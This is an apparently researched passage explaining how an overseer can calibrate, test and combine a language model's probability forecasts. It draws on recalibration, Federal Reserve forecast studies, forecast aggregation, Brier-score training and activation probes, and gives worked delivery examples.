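If the new version has large errors, a small record of known outcomes is enough to update the correction. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a tool that estimates whether a language model's answers are right. The paper reports that Platt scaling, fitted to about 100 known outcomes, cut the tool's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 on subjects outside its training.

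An overseer who changes her prompt every week will never collect 100 outcomes for one version. She can instead fit one map to all versions and give each version's own map more weight as its outcomes come in. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this for groups of questions, giving a group's own map a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of known outcomes. A group's own map gets one-sixth of the weight with ten outcomes and four-fifths with 200, and the shared map gets the rest. At each date, the fit uses only outcomes known by then.

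### When outcomes arrive slowly

Suppose the model makes ten forecasts a week at 80%, and each takes six months to resolve. The overseer needs about 55 outcomes to find out that her correction has stopped working. The model makes 55 forecasts in under six weeks, but the last one resolves more than seven months after the correction stopped working. By then she has adjusted more than 300 forecasts in the wrong direction.

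When an overseer relies on a single repeated question, outcomes can arrive too slowly to test a correction. By the same rule, detecting that the Nasdaq-100 had begun to fall 48% of the time instead of 37.5% would take about 130 independent outcomes. At one outcome every four weeks, that is ten years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. The overseer needs outcomes from many different questions, or she has to decide without a test.

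Early outcomes can also mislead the overseer. Suppose the question is whether a supplier will go bankrupt within a year. A bankruptcy can settle it at any time, but survival can't be confirmed until the year ends. After three months, every resolved case is a bankruptcy, so any model looks far too optimistic. In Wu's data, 18.5% of the resolved cases used for scoring were successes, but only 4.2% of all cases succeeded within 90 days. The overseer should therefore group forecasts by issue date and score each group only after every question in it has passed its deadline.

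While she waits, she can check whether the raw and corrected forecasts would lead to different decisions. If the manager orders backup stock whenever the chance of on-time delivery is below 60%, 80% and 65% both mean no order, so she doesn't need to choose between them. Where the decisions differ, she can apply part of the correction, as she did with the overseas deliveries.

If she has a long record of the event itself, she can also use the base-rate adjustment, which Zając and Dyrek could apply from the fourth forecast. It suits a fixed question about an event whose frequency has been stable for years. The risk with a better-informed model is that the adjustment pulls the average forecast back to the historical frequency, whatever the model has learned. If the model raises all its forecasts because it has seen evidence that a fall has become more likely, the adjustment gradually removes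 the increase.

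## Replacing or combining the forecast with the overseer's own view

The corrections so far rely on records of the model's past forecasts or of how often the event has happened. The purchasing manager may also have her own view of today's delivery. If the model's forecast is 80%, hers is 60%, and she settles on 70%, she is giving her own estimate half the weight, not correcting an error that showed up in the record. She could do this even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Whether it helps depends mainly on whether she has information about the delivery that the model lacks.

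### What a less informed opinion costs

Let f be the model's forecast, v the overseer's own estimate and y the outcome. If she gives her estimate a weight of w, the new forecast is f + w(v − f), and its average squared error is

average of (y − f)² − 2w × average of (y − f)(v − f) + w² × average of (v − f)²

Suppose the model already uses everything the overseer knows, and reports its true expectation. Its errors are then uncorrelated with anything it knows, including how far her estimate is likely to differ from its own. Any random noise in her estimate is unrelated to the errors too. The middle term is therefore zero, which leaves

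added error = w² × average squared disagreement

If the overseer's estimate and the model's forecast typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average squared disagreement is 0.04. Replacing the forecast with her estimate adds 0.04 to the Brier score. Giving her estimate half the weight adds 0.01, and giving it one-tenth adds 0.0004.

For example, suppose the model gives half of the deliveries a 90% chance of arriving on time and the other half 50%, and both forecasts are accurate. The manager can't tell the deliveries apart and gives each of them 70%. The model's Brier score is 0.17 and hers is 0.21. The averages of their forecasts, 80% and 60%, score 0.18. If she compares this only with her own score, she will conclude that averaging worked well, although she would have done better to use the model's forecasts unchanged.

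The result doesn't hold for a badly calibrated model. If the model is overconfident, pulling its forecasts towards almost any moderate number can improve them, even if the number contains no information about the case. The overseer could get that gain by using the record to recalibrate the model's forecasts, so to find out whether her opinion adds anything, she has to compare the combined forecast with the recalibrated one.

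### When the overseer knows something the model does not

If the overseer has information that the model lacks, her disagreement can predict the model's errors. Let C be the average of (y − f)(v − f) and D the average squared disagreement. The best weight and the resulting gain are

best w = C / D

gain = C² / D

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* shows that when a language model is combined with an outside forecast, any positive weight below twice the best weight improves the forecast. The same range applies to a partial correction.

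Suppose the model gives every delivery 80%, and the manager phones the hauliers, which the model can't do. The true chance is 90% after good news and 70% after bad news, but she overreacts and says 100% or 60%. She still disagrees with the model by 20 points, so D is 0.04, but C is now 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The best weight is one half, which lowers the Brier score by 0.01, as much as the same weight raised it in the earlier example. Her own forecasts score 0.16, the same as the model's, so an opinion can improve a forecast without being more accurate itself.

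She will rarely have such information about every delivery. Suppose she has it for one in ten, and that her disagreements elsewhere are just as large but contain nothing useful. The best single weight for all deliveries is then 0.05, which gains 0.0001. Using a weight of one half for the deliveries she phoned about and zero for the rest gains 0.001, ten times as much. She should therefore intervene only where she can name something the model is likely to have missed.

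When the overseer can name a relevant fact that the model lacks, giving it to the model often works better than averaging her forecast with the model's. For example, if she mentions a dock strike, the model can combine that fact with the information it has about a ship's route, whereas a weighted average adjusts every affected forecast by the same rule.

### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

#### The staff and commercial forecasters

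Economists have tested these ideas on the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years. Once they are released, researchers can check whether outsiders would have gained by seeing them earlier. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996 working paper, published in 2000) compared staff forecasts up to 1991 with commercial forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Blue Chip survey of about 50 firms, and the forecasting company DRI.

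Romer and Romer wanted to know whether a commercial forecaster would have gained from the staff forecast, which is a different question from who was more accurate. They ran this regression separately for each source and for each number of quarters ahead:

commercial forecaster's error = a + b × (staff forecast − commercial forecast) + residual

If b is 0, the commercial forecaster should ignore the staff's forecast. If b is 0.5, the best forecast is halfway between the two. If b is 1, the commercial forecaster should replace its own forecast with the staff's.

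For inflation beyond the current quarter, b was typically between 1 and 1.5, so a forecaster who had also seen the staff's forecast should have given its own essentially no weight. The estimates stayed near 1 when Romer and Romer left out 1979 to 1984, when the staff had correctly foreseen a sharp fall in inflation. They barely changed when the comparison used the staff's forecast from a month earlier. The staff's forecast was only slightly less useful to someone who knew several commercial forecasts at once. The results for economic growth varied more, and some estimates of b were well below 1.

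Romer and Romer thought the staff's advantage most likely came from the Fed devoting far more resources to forecasting. They doubted that it came from seeing data early, because the staff received official figures at most a few days before the public. The purchasing manager is in a similar position if she has read the same documents as the model, but less thoroughly.

#### The committee that sees the staff forecast

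Commercial forecasters could not see the Greenbook, but the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, gets it about a week before each meeting. Its members also submit their own forecasts, which the Fed summarizes for Congress. They could adopt the staff's numbers, and they know more than the staff about their own intentions. In 2008 Romer and Romer tested whether the committee's changes improved the forecasts, and found that for inflation and unemployment the best prediction put almost all the weight on the staff's forecast.

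Nunes (2013) reproduced this result in *Do central banks' forecasts take into account public opinion and views?* by regressing outcomes on both forecasts. The table shows the weights, with standard errors in brackets, and the mean squared errors of the staff, committee and White House forecasts.

| Series | Weight on staff | Weight on committee | Staff's error | Committee's error | White House's error |
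|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.05 (0.42) | −0.07 (0.40) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Unemployment | 0.91 (0.33) | 0.04 (0.34) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Real growth | 0.26 (0.40) | 0.57 (0.43) | 1.79 | 1.69 | 2.45 |

The committee had the staff's inflation forecast, but its own was less accurate. Its growth forecast was slightly more accurate than the staff's. The standard errors are large, partly because the two forecasts are usually close, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The true weight on the committee's inflation forecast could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.7. These results therefore don't show whether the committee added information.

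Nunes also looked at how the committee changed the staff's forecasts. On average, the committee's forecasts lay between the staff's and the White House's. About three-quarters of the time, the committee and private forecasters were on the same side of the staff's inflation forecast, either both higher or both lower. Nunes concludes that the committee gave public views more weight than their accuracy justified. It had moved a good forecast towards less informed ones, which is the mistake that the w² formula describes.

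#### Replies in defence of the committee

The committee may not have been trying to minimize squared error. Nunes quotes a report of remarks by Vincent Reinhart, a former Fed official, who said the members are not there primarily as forecasters and must answer politically for their decisions. Ellison and Sargent also defended the committee in 2012, arguing that it wants policies that work tolerably well even if the staff's model is wrong, so its forecasts reflect the possibilities it wants to guard against. Nunes considers this argument compatible with his own findings.

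An overseer may also have good reasons to act more cautiously than a forecast suggests. If so, she can leave the forecast unchanged and adjust the decision, for example by raising the probability of on-time delivery below which she orders backup stock. If she changes the forecast instead, people who later use her number won't know how much of it is prediction and how much is caution.

The 2008 study also had little data. In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Christina Romer called it "our first pass at this topic". Later studies have been more favorable to the committee. Ellis and Liu (2013), in *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?*, looked at two groups of members separately. The regional Reserve Bank presidents' forecasts of growth and unemployment added value to the staff's, as did the Washington governors' forecasts of inflation. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC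 versus the staff, revisited*, report that policymakers have improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and have added more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This fits the earlier point that the weight given to an overseer's view should vary with the case, though splitting a small record into groups also makes chance successes more likely.

Choosing between the staff's forecast and the committee's may make little difference to accuracy. According to Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast*, which uses data up to 2017, the two forecasts of the following year's growth differed by an average of 0.21 percentage points. If these differences were roughly normally distributed, the average squared difference was about 0.07. Even if the committee knew nothing that the staff didn't, using its forecast instead of the staff's would have added only about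 4% to a mean squared error like the 1.79 in the table.

#### An advantage that faded

The staff's advantage over outsiders did not last. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) split the data at the end of 1991 and regressed outcomes on the staff's forecast and the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table shows the weights on the two forecasts.

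| Forecast | Private, 1974–1991 | Staff, 1974–1991 | Private, 1992–2001 | Staff, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | −0.53 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Growth, current quarter | 0.14 | 0.83 | −0.33 | 0.86 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.28 | −0.97 |

The staff kept its lead for the current quarter, where many specialists can follow monthly data in detail. The weight on its year-ahead inflation forecasts fell from 1.57 to a statistically insignificant 0.28. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that part of the earlier lead came from inside knowledge of how much inflation the Fed would tolerate. In the 1990s the Fed made its aims clearer and began to explain its decisions, so outsiders could learn much of what the staff knew.

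A forecaster who knows more about the economy can still do badly when there is little left to predict, so the low weights for the later period don't mean that private forecasters had caught up with the staff. Four quarters ahead, the staff's mean squared error for inflation was still 24% below that of a naive forecast (the average of the past year's inflation), while the private forecasters' was 18% above it. But inflation had become so stable that the two forecasts together explained only a tenth of its variation, and 40 quarters were too few to show a clear lead. For growth a year ahead, the staff's forecasts were less accurate than the historical average.

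In *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* (2019), Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan repeated the regression over moving windows of 60 meetings, about seven and a half years, using data from 1984 to 2015. They adapted the test for changing bias that Croushore used. They found that the staff's lead over the Blue Chip survey in forecasting inflation and growth for the current and next quarter faded in the early 2000s. One of the breaks they found for inflation came around 2003, when the committee began to include guidance about future policy in its statements.

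The weight given to an overseer's view can go out of date, just as a correction map can. The Fed's lead shrank because outsiders learned more of what the staff knew. With AI models, the gap will probably widen more often than it shrinks, as developers release better versions and give them access to more documents. A weight based on the manager's record against last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

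### Why averages of forecasts are often too cautious

Researchers who combine many people's probabilities often push the average away from 50%, because each person has only part of the information. This usually makes the average more accurate, but it doesn't by itself justify an overseer doing the same to a single model's forecast.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 67%. If they saw different flips, the odds double again to 4 to 1, or 80%. Averaging the forecasts gives 67% in both cases, and the forecasts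 alone don't show which case applies.

In the *partial-information framework*, forecasters give different probabilities because they know different things, and each probability is accurate given what that forecaster knows. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) proves that any fixed weighted average of such forecasts is too cautious if the forecasts sometimes disagree. Averaging gives full weight to what everyone knows but dilutes what only one forecaster knows.

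For forecasts of quantities, a formula gives the best weights. Measure each forecast as a departure from the long-run average. Let A and B be the variances of the two forecasts, which show how much information each forecaster has, and let S be their covariance, which shows how much they share. The best weights are

weight on first = B(A − S) / (AB − S²)

weight on second = A(B − S) / (AB − S²)

| First forecaster's information (A) | Second forecaster's information (B) | Shared (S) | Weight on first | Weight on second |
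|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In every row except the bottom one, the weights add up to more than 1, so the best combination lies further from the long-run average than an ordinary weighted average would. In the bottom row, the first forecaster knows everything the second knows. Satopää and colleagues prove that S then equals B, which makes the weights exactly 1 and 0, so the best forecast is the first forecaster's, unchanged. The same holds for probabilities. If one person has seen both coin flips and says 80%, nobody should raise this to 90%, or lower it because someone who saw only one flip says 67%.

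An overseer's agreement with the model should raise her confidence only if she relied on separate evidence. If the manager reads the same contracts as the model and both put the chance of on-time delivery at 80%, her agreement is no reason to be more confident. If she reached 80% from separate evidence, and half of such deliveries arrive on time overall, each forecast contributes odds of 4 to 1, and the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%.

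*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* emphasizes that the push should be away from the base rate, which is not always the same as away from 50%. Satopää describes two doctors who each give a patient a 90% chance of being healthy, one based on a scan and the other on a blood test. If 95% of such patients are healthy, both results are slightly bad news. If the tests give independent evidence, the combined odds of being healthy are 9 × 9 / 19, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would have moved it in the wrong direction. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset.

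Noise can also make an average too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) points out that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

Averaging works best when people have the same information and differ only by random error. In Satopää's example, 787 people at a country fair in 1906 guessed the weight of an ox. They had all looked at the same animal, and their average guess was one pound off. Repeated runs of a model on the same documents also share the same information, so an overseer can average them without correcting for evidence that some runs lacked. Runs that make their own searches may each find different evidence, so their average can be too cautious. This may be one reason why the fixed stretch helped Alur and colleagues' system, but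 it doesn't justify stretching the forecast from a single run.

### A weaker forecaster that improved a stronger one

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* provides the best recent evidence that a less accurate opinion can be worth some weight. The study used 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had an outside probability from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. Four open language models gave their own probabilities without seeing the outside one or being able to search. The language models represent the overseer here because they were the weaker forecasters.

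The researchers used what they call a competence gate to combine the forecasts. It learns a weight for each forecaster from resolved questions. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, and they differ between the nine sources of questions. The gate then recalibrates the combined forecast.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Outside probability, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
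| One set of weights for all sources, recalibrated | 0.0743 |
| Competence gate | 0.0732 |

The best language model's Brier score was 25% higher (worse) than that of the recalibrated outside probability, yet the gate lowered the outside probability's score by 0.0025, or 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The outside probability had already been recalibrated, so the gain can't come merely from fixing its calibration. More complicated ways of combining the forecasts were not clearly better than the gate.

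The language models helped most where the outside source was probably less well informed. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the gate improved the score from 0.0731 to 0.0694. On Polymarket, where traders bet real money, it improved the score only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, which could be chance. Across the markets and crowds, the language models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 for those with the most. An overseer facing a model that has read everything she has is closer to the case with the most participants.

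The models answered after the events had happened. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's stated knowledge cutoff, but the models could still have seen some outcomes. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gate gained 0.0023, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.0004 to a gain of 0.0049. That is close to the original estimate but too imprecise to confirm it.

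### Testing whether an opinion earns any weight

The manager can run the same kind of test on her own opinions:

1. Before she looks at the model's forecast, she writes down her own probability and notes whether she has information that the model lacks.
2. Once the outcomes are known, she fits a weight to the earlier cases.
3. She applies this weight to later cases and compares the Brier score with that of the model's forecast alone, recalibrated on the same earlier cases if it needs it.
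4. She keeps the weight only if the combined forecast does better on the later cases.

The order in the first step matters. In the gate study, showing the language models the outside probability first cut the most that a combination could gain by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A manager who has already seen the 80% forecast will probably also move her estimate towards it, so it will reflect less of what only she knows.

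The fitted weight is the sum of (y − f)(v − f) divided by the sum of (v − f)². Here are six deliveries, worked by hand:

| Delivery | Model (f) | Manager (v) | Outcome (y) | (y − f)(v − f) | (v − f)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | on time (1) | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 80% | 50% | late (0) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | 80% | on time (1) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| D | 70% | 90% | late (0) | −0.14 | 0.04 |
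| E | 80% | 60% | on time (1) | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| F | 50% | 70% | on time (1) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.22** | **0.29** |

The weight is 0.22 / 0.29 = 0.76, which would mean she should mostly trust herself, but its standard error is about 1, and the numerator would be negative without delivery B. Six outcomes are too few to tell whether the manager knows a great deal or made a lucky guess.

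The number of outcomes she needs depends on how often and how strongly she disagrees with the model. With typical disagreements of 20 points and a Brier score of about 0.2, she needs about 160 outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a true weight of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. For a true weight of 0.2, she needs about 980. Using the fitted weight improves accuracy on average much sooner, after about 20 outcomes in the first case and 125 in the second. Until then, she should start from a weight of zero and move only part of the way towards the fitted value, since she usually knows less than the model.

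A more general version of the test regresses the outcome on both forecasts, with a separate coefficient for each:

outcome = a + b × model's forecast + c × overseer's estimate + residual

This recalibrates the model and weights her opinion in one step. For probabilities, she can fit a logistic regression with log-odds as the predictors, which is Platt scaling with her estimate as an extra predictor. Either way, she should compare the result with the same regression without her estimate. If the model is overconfident, a regression that forces the weights to add up to 1 can give a positive c even though her estimate only pulls the forecasts towards the middle.

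Hoesch and colleagues warn against reading the coefficients as measures of accuracy. When two forecasts are strongly correlated or biased, the more accurate one doesn't always get a weight that reflects its accuracy. The overseer should therefore decide by the scores on later cases. She should also score the cases where she noted extra information separately, because her view may be useful for the few deliveries she phoned about even if its weight across all deliveries is near zero.

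## Drawing on what the model itself knows about its errors

A correction map treats all 80% forecasts alike because the overseer can't tell them apart. The model might be able to, since it has processed each case and may have information about which of its answers are unreliable. Developers and overseers have tried to use this information by showing the model its track record, training it to state accurate probabilities, and reading its internal activity. Another method corrects forecasts that contradict each other, which can be done without knowing the outcomes.

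### Showing the model its record

The purchasing manager could paste the records of her 200 deliveries into the prompt and ask the model to revise today's forecast. The model could base the revision on both its past errors and all the information it has about the delivery.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this. Four language models each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stated a confidence for each answer and received a score. The researchers then placed the whole record, including labels such as "overconfident", before questions from three other tests on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics. They did this with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

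| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The record lowered the calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04, and the gain carried over to subjects the record didn't cover. Reasoning lowered the error much more, partly because it made overconfident models right more often. When the models reasoned, the record slightly worsened their ranking of right and wrong answers. They therefore seem to have used it as a general warning to be less confident, and a correction map can also lower their confidence overall.

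The models also seem to have made little use of the scores themselves. Replacing the logarithmic score with a linear one hardly changed the results, even though a linear score rewards stating the highest allowed confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. A record of ten questions worked about as well as a record of 50, and in one test a record of 100 raised the calibration error from 0.329 to 0.382.

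Fang and colleagues say the method needs no labelled calibration data, but the 50 questions have known answers, which an overseer could have used to fit a recalibration map. They did not compare the two approaches. On school mathematics, the record alone reduced the smallest model's calibration error only from 0.833 to 0.770, and a few known outcomes from the same test would have allowed a far larger correction. Shorter prompts are even less dependable. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three examples in the prompt improved all three models' stated confidence on mathematics but worsened it on trivia.

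#### Lessons from resolved forecasts

Larger gains have come from having a model write lessons about its past forecasts. Chang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastCompass*, built a system that reviews each week's resolved questions and compares the original reasoning with an analysis written after the outcome. It then revises two sets of notes for each type of question, one on which evidence tends to matter and one on how confident to be. The table shows Brier scores averaged over four weeks, with the squared gaps summed over all possible outcomes.

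| Model and benchmark | No notes | Notes from the first review only | Notes revised weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.134 | 0.118 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.243 | 0.216 |

The organization of the notes mattered, since GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena stayed at 0.150 when it simply wrote reflections on its past forecasts. On FutureX, removing the advice about confidence worsened its score from 0.187 to 0.205, and removing the notes on evidence worsened it to 0.207. Part of the gain therefore came from better use of evidence, which no correction map can provide. GPT-5-mini's notes also helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, and older notes usually helped in later weeks, though unevenly. The tests sorted new questions into familiar types where possible,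 so they are weaker evidence about a wholly new domain.

Feedback doesn't always lead a model to abandon bad forecasts. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, which forecast 330 events and could revise their forecasts daily. In one experiment, every agent started from the weakest agent's forecasts. As questions resolved, the agents learned that these forecasts were scoring worse than making none. They improved the forecasts, but no agent reached the score for making none by the end, although several had done so when they started from their own forecasts. Some agents also made overconfident mistakes because they treated lessons in their own notes as established facts. Notes still helped overall, since all three models tested without them did worse.

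An overseer who shows the model its record should stop applying the recalibration map fitted to that record, or she may correct a bias that the model has already corrected.

### Training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities

A developer can build feedback on forecast errors into the model's training. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the negative Brier score as the reward for each forecast, so the reward falls with the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The expected squared gap is smallest when the stated probability equals the true chance, so a model can't raise its expected reward by exaggerating or hedging.

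Answering questions is harder to reward, because the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. Rewarding only correct answers gives it no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore used this reward, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Log loss would not work in place of the squared gap, because an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

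Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested on six other sets of questions. The table shows calibration errors.

| Method | Same kind of question | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 0.07 | 0.24 |
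| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Only part of the gain carried over to new questions. The error there was 0.21, which is about half the untrained model's error but seven times the error on familiar questions, so an overseer would still need outcomes from the new domain.

Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier on two of their biological domains and tested it on the third. Measured by the Brier score, it kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of a classifier trained on all three. Its calibration transferred to the new domain, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. They caution that calibration may have transferred because half of the hypotheses in every domain were true. A classifier that has learned to keep its average forecast near 50% will look well calibrated in any domain where about half of the hypotheses are true.

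Results on real events are similar. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B with a log score on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, then tested it on 293 later questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size without this training, which had a Brier score of 0.211.

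A correction map might have achieved much of this improvement. Shifting the untrained model's forecasts by the average gap in each band, calculated after the outcomes were known, would have lowered the Brier score by at least 0.218², or 0.047, compared with the 0.068 reduction from training. The study doesn't include such a map. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls for comparing training with an external correction on the same data, model and computing budget.

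*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained on outcomes may drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough passes over the data, and suggests stopping training early. Most overseers can't train the model, but they can ask the developer whether it scored the model on outcomes during training.

### Reading a probability from the model's internal activity

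As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these activations and estimates whether the model's answer will prove correct. Building one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer many questions with known outcomes, and save its activations.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit the probe to predict these marks from the activations, without changing the model.
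4. For a new question, use the probe's probability in place of the one the model states.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tried this on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, and on two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Each model received a question with news articles, gave an answer and stated its confidence.

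| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUC, stated | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probe for the Eternis model corrected its confidence levels but was no better than the model's stated confidence at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. When its stated confidence was 93%, the model was right only 70% of the time. An overseer could learn that from a record of the model's past answers and their outcomes, and a correction map fitted to the same outcomes might have worked as well as the probe.

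The probes for the GLM models also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did, which suggests that the activations contained information the stated confidence lacked. However, some of the written reasoning revealed an answer or a probability before the end, which could have helped the probe. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage in AUC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it was no longer statistically significant.

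Their tests on competition mathematics compared the probe directly with correction maps. For a model already trained to state accurate confidence, an isotonic map had a lower calibration error (0.125) than the probe (0.143). The probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

#### What a probe needs

Probes depend heavily on labelled data. Each GLM probe learned from 11,835 answers to 3,945 resolved questions, and the researchers used another 1,930 answers to choose among probes. The manager has only 200 deliveries. She would also need a new probe for each new version of the model and access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial models rarely give to customers.

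The benefit shrinks on unfamiliar questions. The Eternis probe had a calibration error of 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for the stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera articles, the errors were 0.140 and 0.178. A simpler probe that Damani and colleagues fitted did worse, with its error rising from 0.10 on familiar questions to 0.38 on the six other sets, almost as high as the untrained model's 0.40.

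A probe may still reveal influences that a model's explanation leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues removed single news articles from the prompt and found 460 cases where this moved the Eternis model's forecast by more than five points. In 107 of them, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. An overseer who asks a model why it is confident should not assume the explanation is complete.

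### Repairing contradictions without outcomes

Yuan and colleagues improved their forecasts by making related answers consistent. Such a repair can be safe because moving to the nearest consistent forecast brings it closer to the truth whatever happens. Suppose the model gives a delivery a 70% chance of arriving on time and, asked separately, a 40% chance of arriving late. The two should add up to 100%, so the smallest repair subtracts five percentage points from each, giving 65% and 35%. The total squared error falls by 0.005 either way, from 0.25 to 0.245 if the delivery is on time and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it is late.

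This works because both possible outcomes lie in the set of consistent answers. Moving a point to the nearest place in such a set, provided the set has no dents or holes, brings it closer to everything in the set:

squared error before ≥ squared error after + (distance moved)²

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song et al., 2026) extends this idea to contradictions between two models. Its method corrects a strong but badly calibrated model using a weaker, better-calibrated one as a reference. The reference could be the strong model itself before its developer fine-tuned it to follow instructions, since this fine-tuning often makes a model more capable but less well calibrated.

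In their example, the strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half the cases (group A) and 70% in the other half (group B). The reference always gives 50% and is calibrated, so half the investments must double. But the strong model's forecasts average only 40%. The smallest change that brings the average to 50% adds ten points to each forecast, giving 20% and 80%. The table compares the excess Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and true frequency, in three possible worlds.

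| True frequency in group A | True frequency in group B | Excess, raw forecasts | Excess, repaired forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The repair gains exactly 0.01 in every world where half of the investments double. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference is calibrated, their method never increases the expected loss, and strictly reduces it whenever the two models contradict each other. The proof covers both log loss and the Brier score, with a suitable measure of distance for each. The method needs unlabelled cases to estimate how the two models' forecasts are related, but it doesn't need outcomes. In tests on several families of open models, it lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error and performed about as well as methods that used labels.

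Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can guarantee calibration in a new domain without target labels. The method is consistent with their proof because it guarantees only an improvement. Repaired forecasts can still be miscalibrated, as in the bottom row of the table, where investments with a repaired forecast of 20% double 90% of the time. The method also assumes a reference known to be calibrated in the new domain, which their proof doesn't allow.

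Kong and colleagues show how the guarantee weakens as the reference's calibration error grows. If only 40% of the investments double, the strong model's average was right and the repair worsens the score by 0.01. The repair helps only if the true rate is above 45%, halfway between the two averages. A reference that was calibrated in old domains may not be calibrated in a new one, and the overseer can't check this without outcomes.

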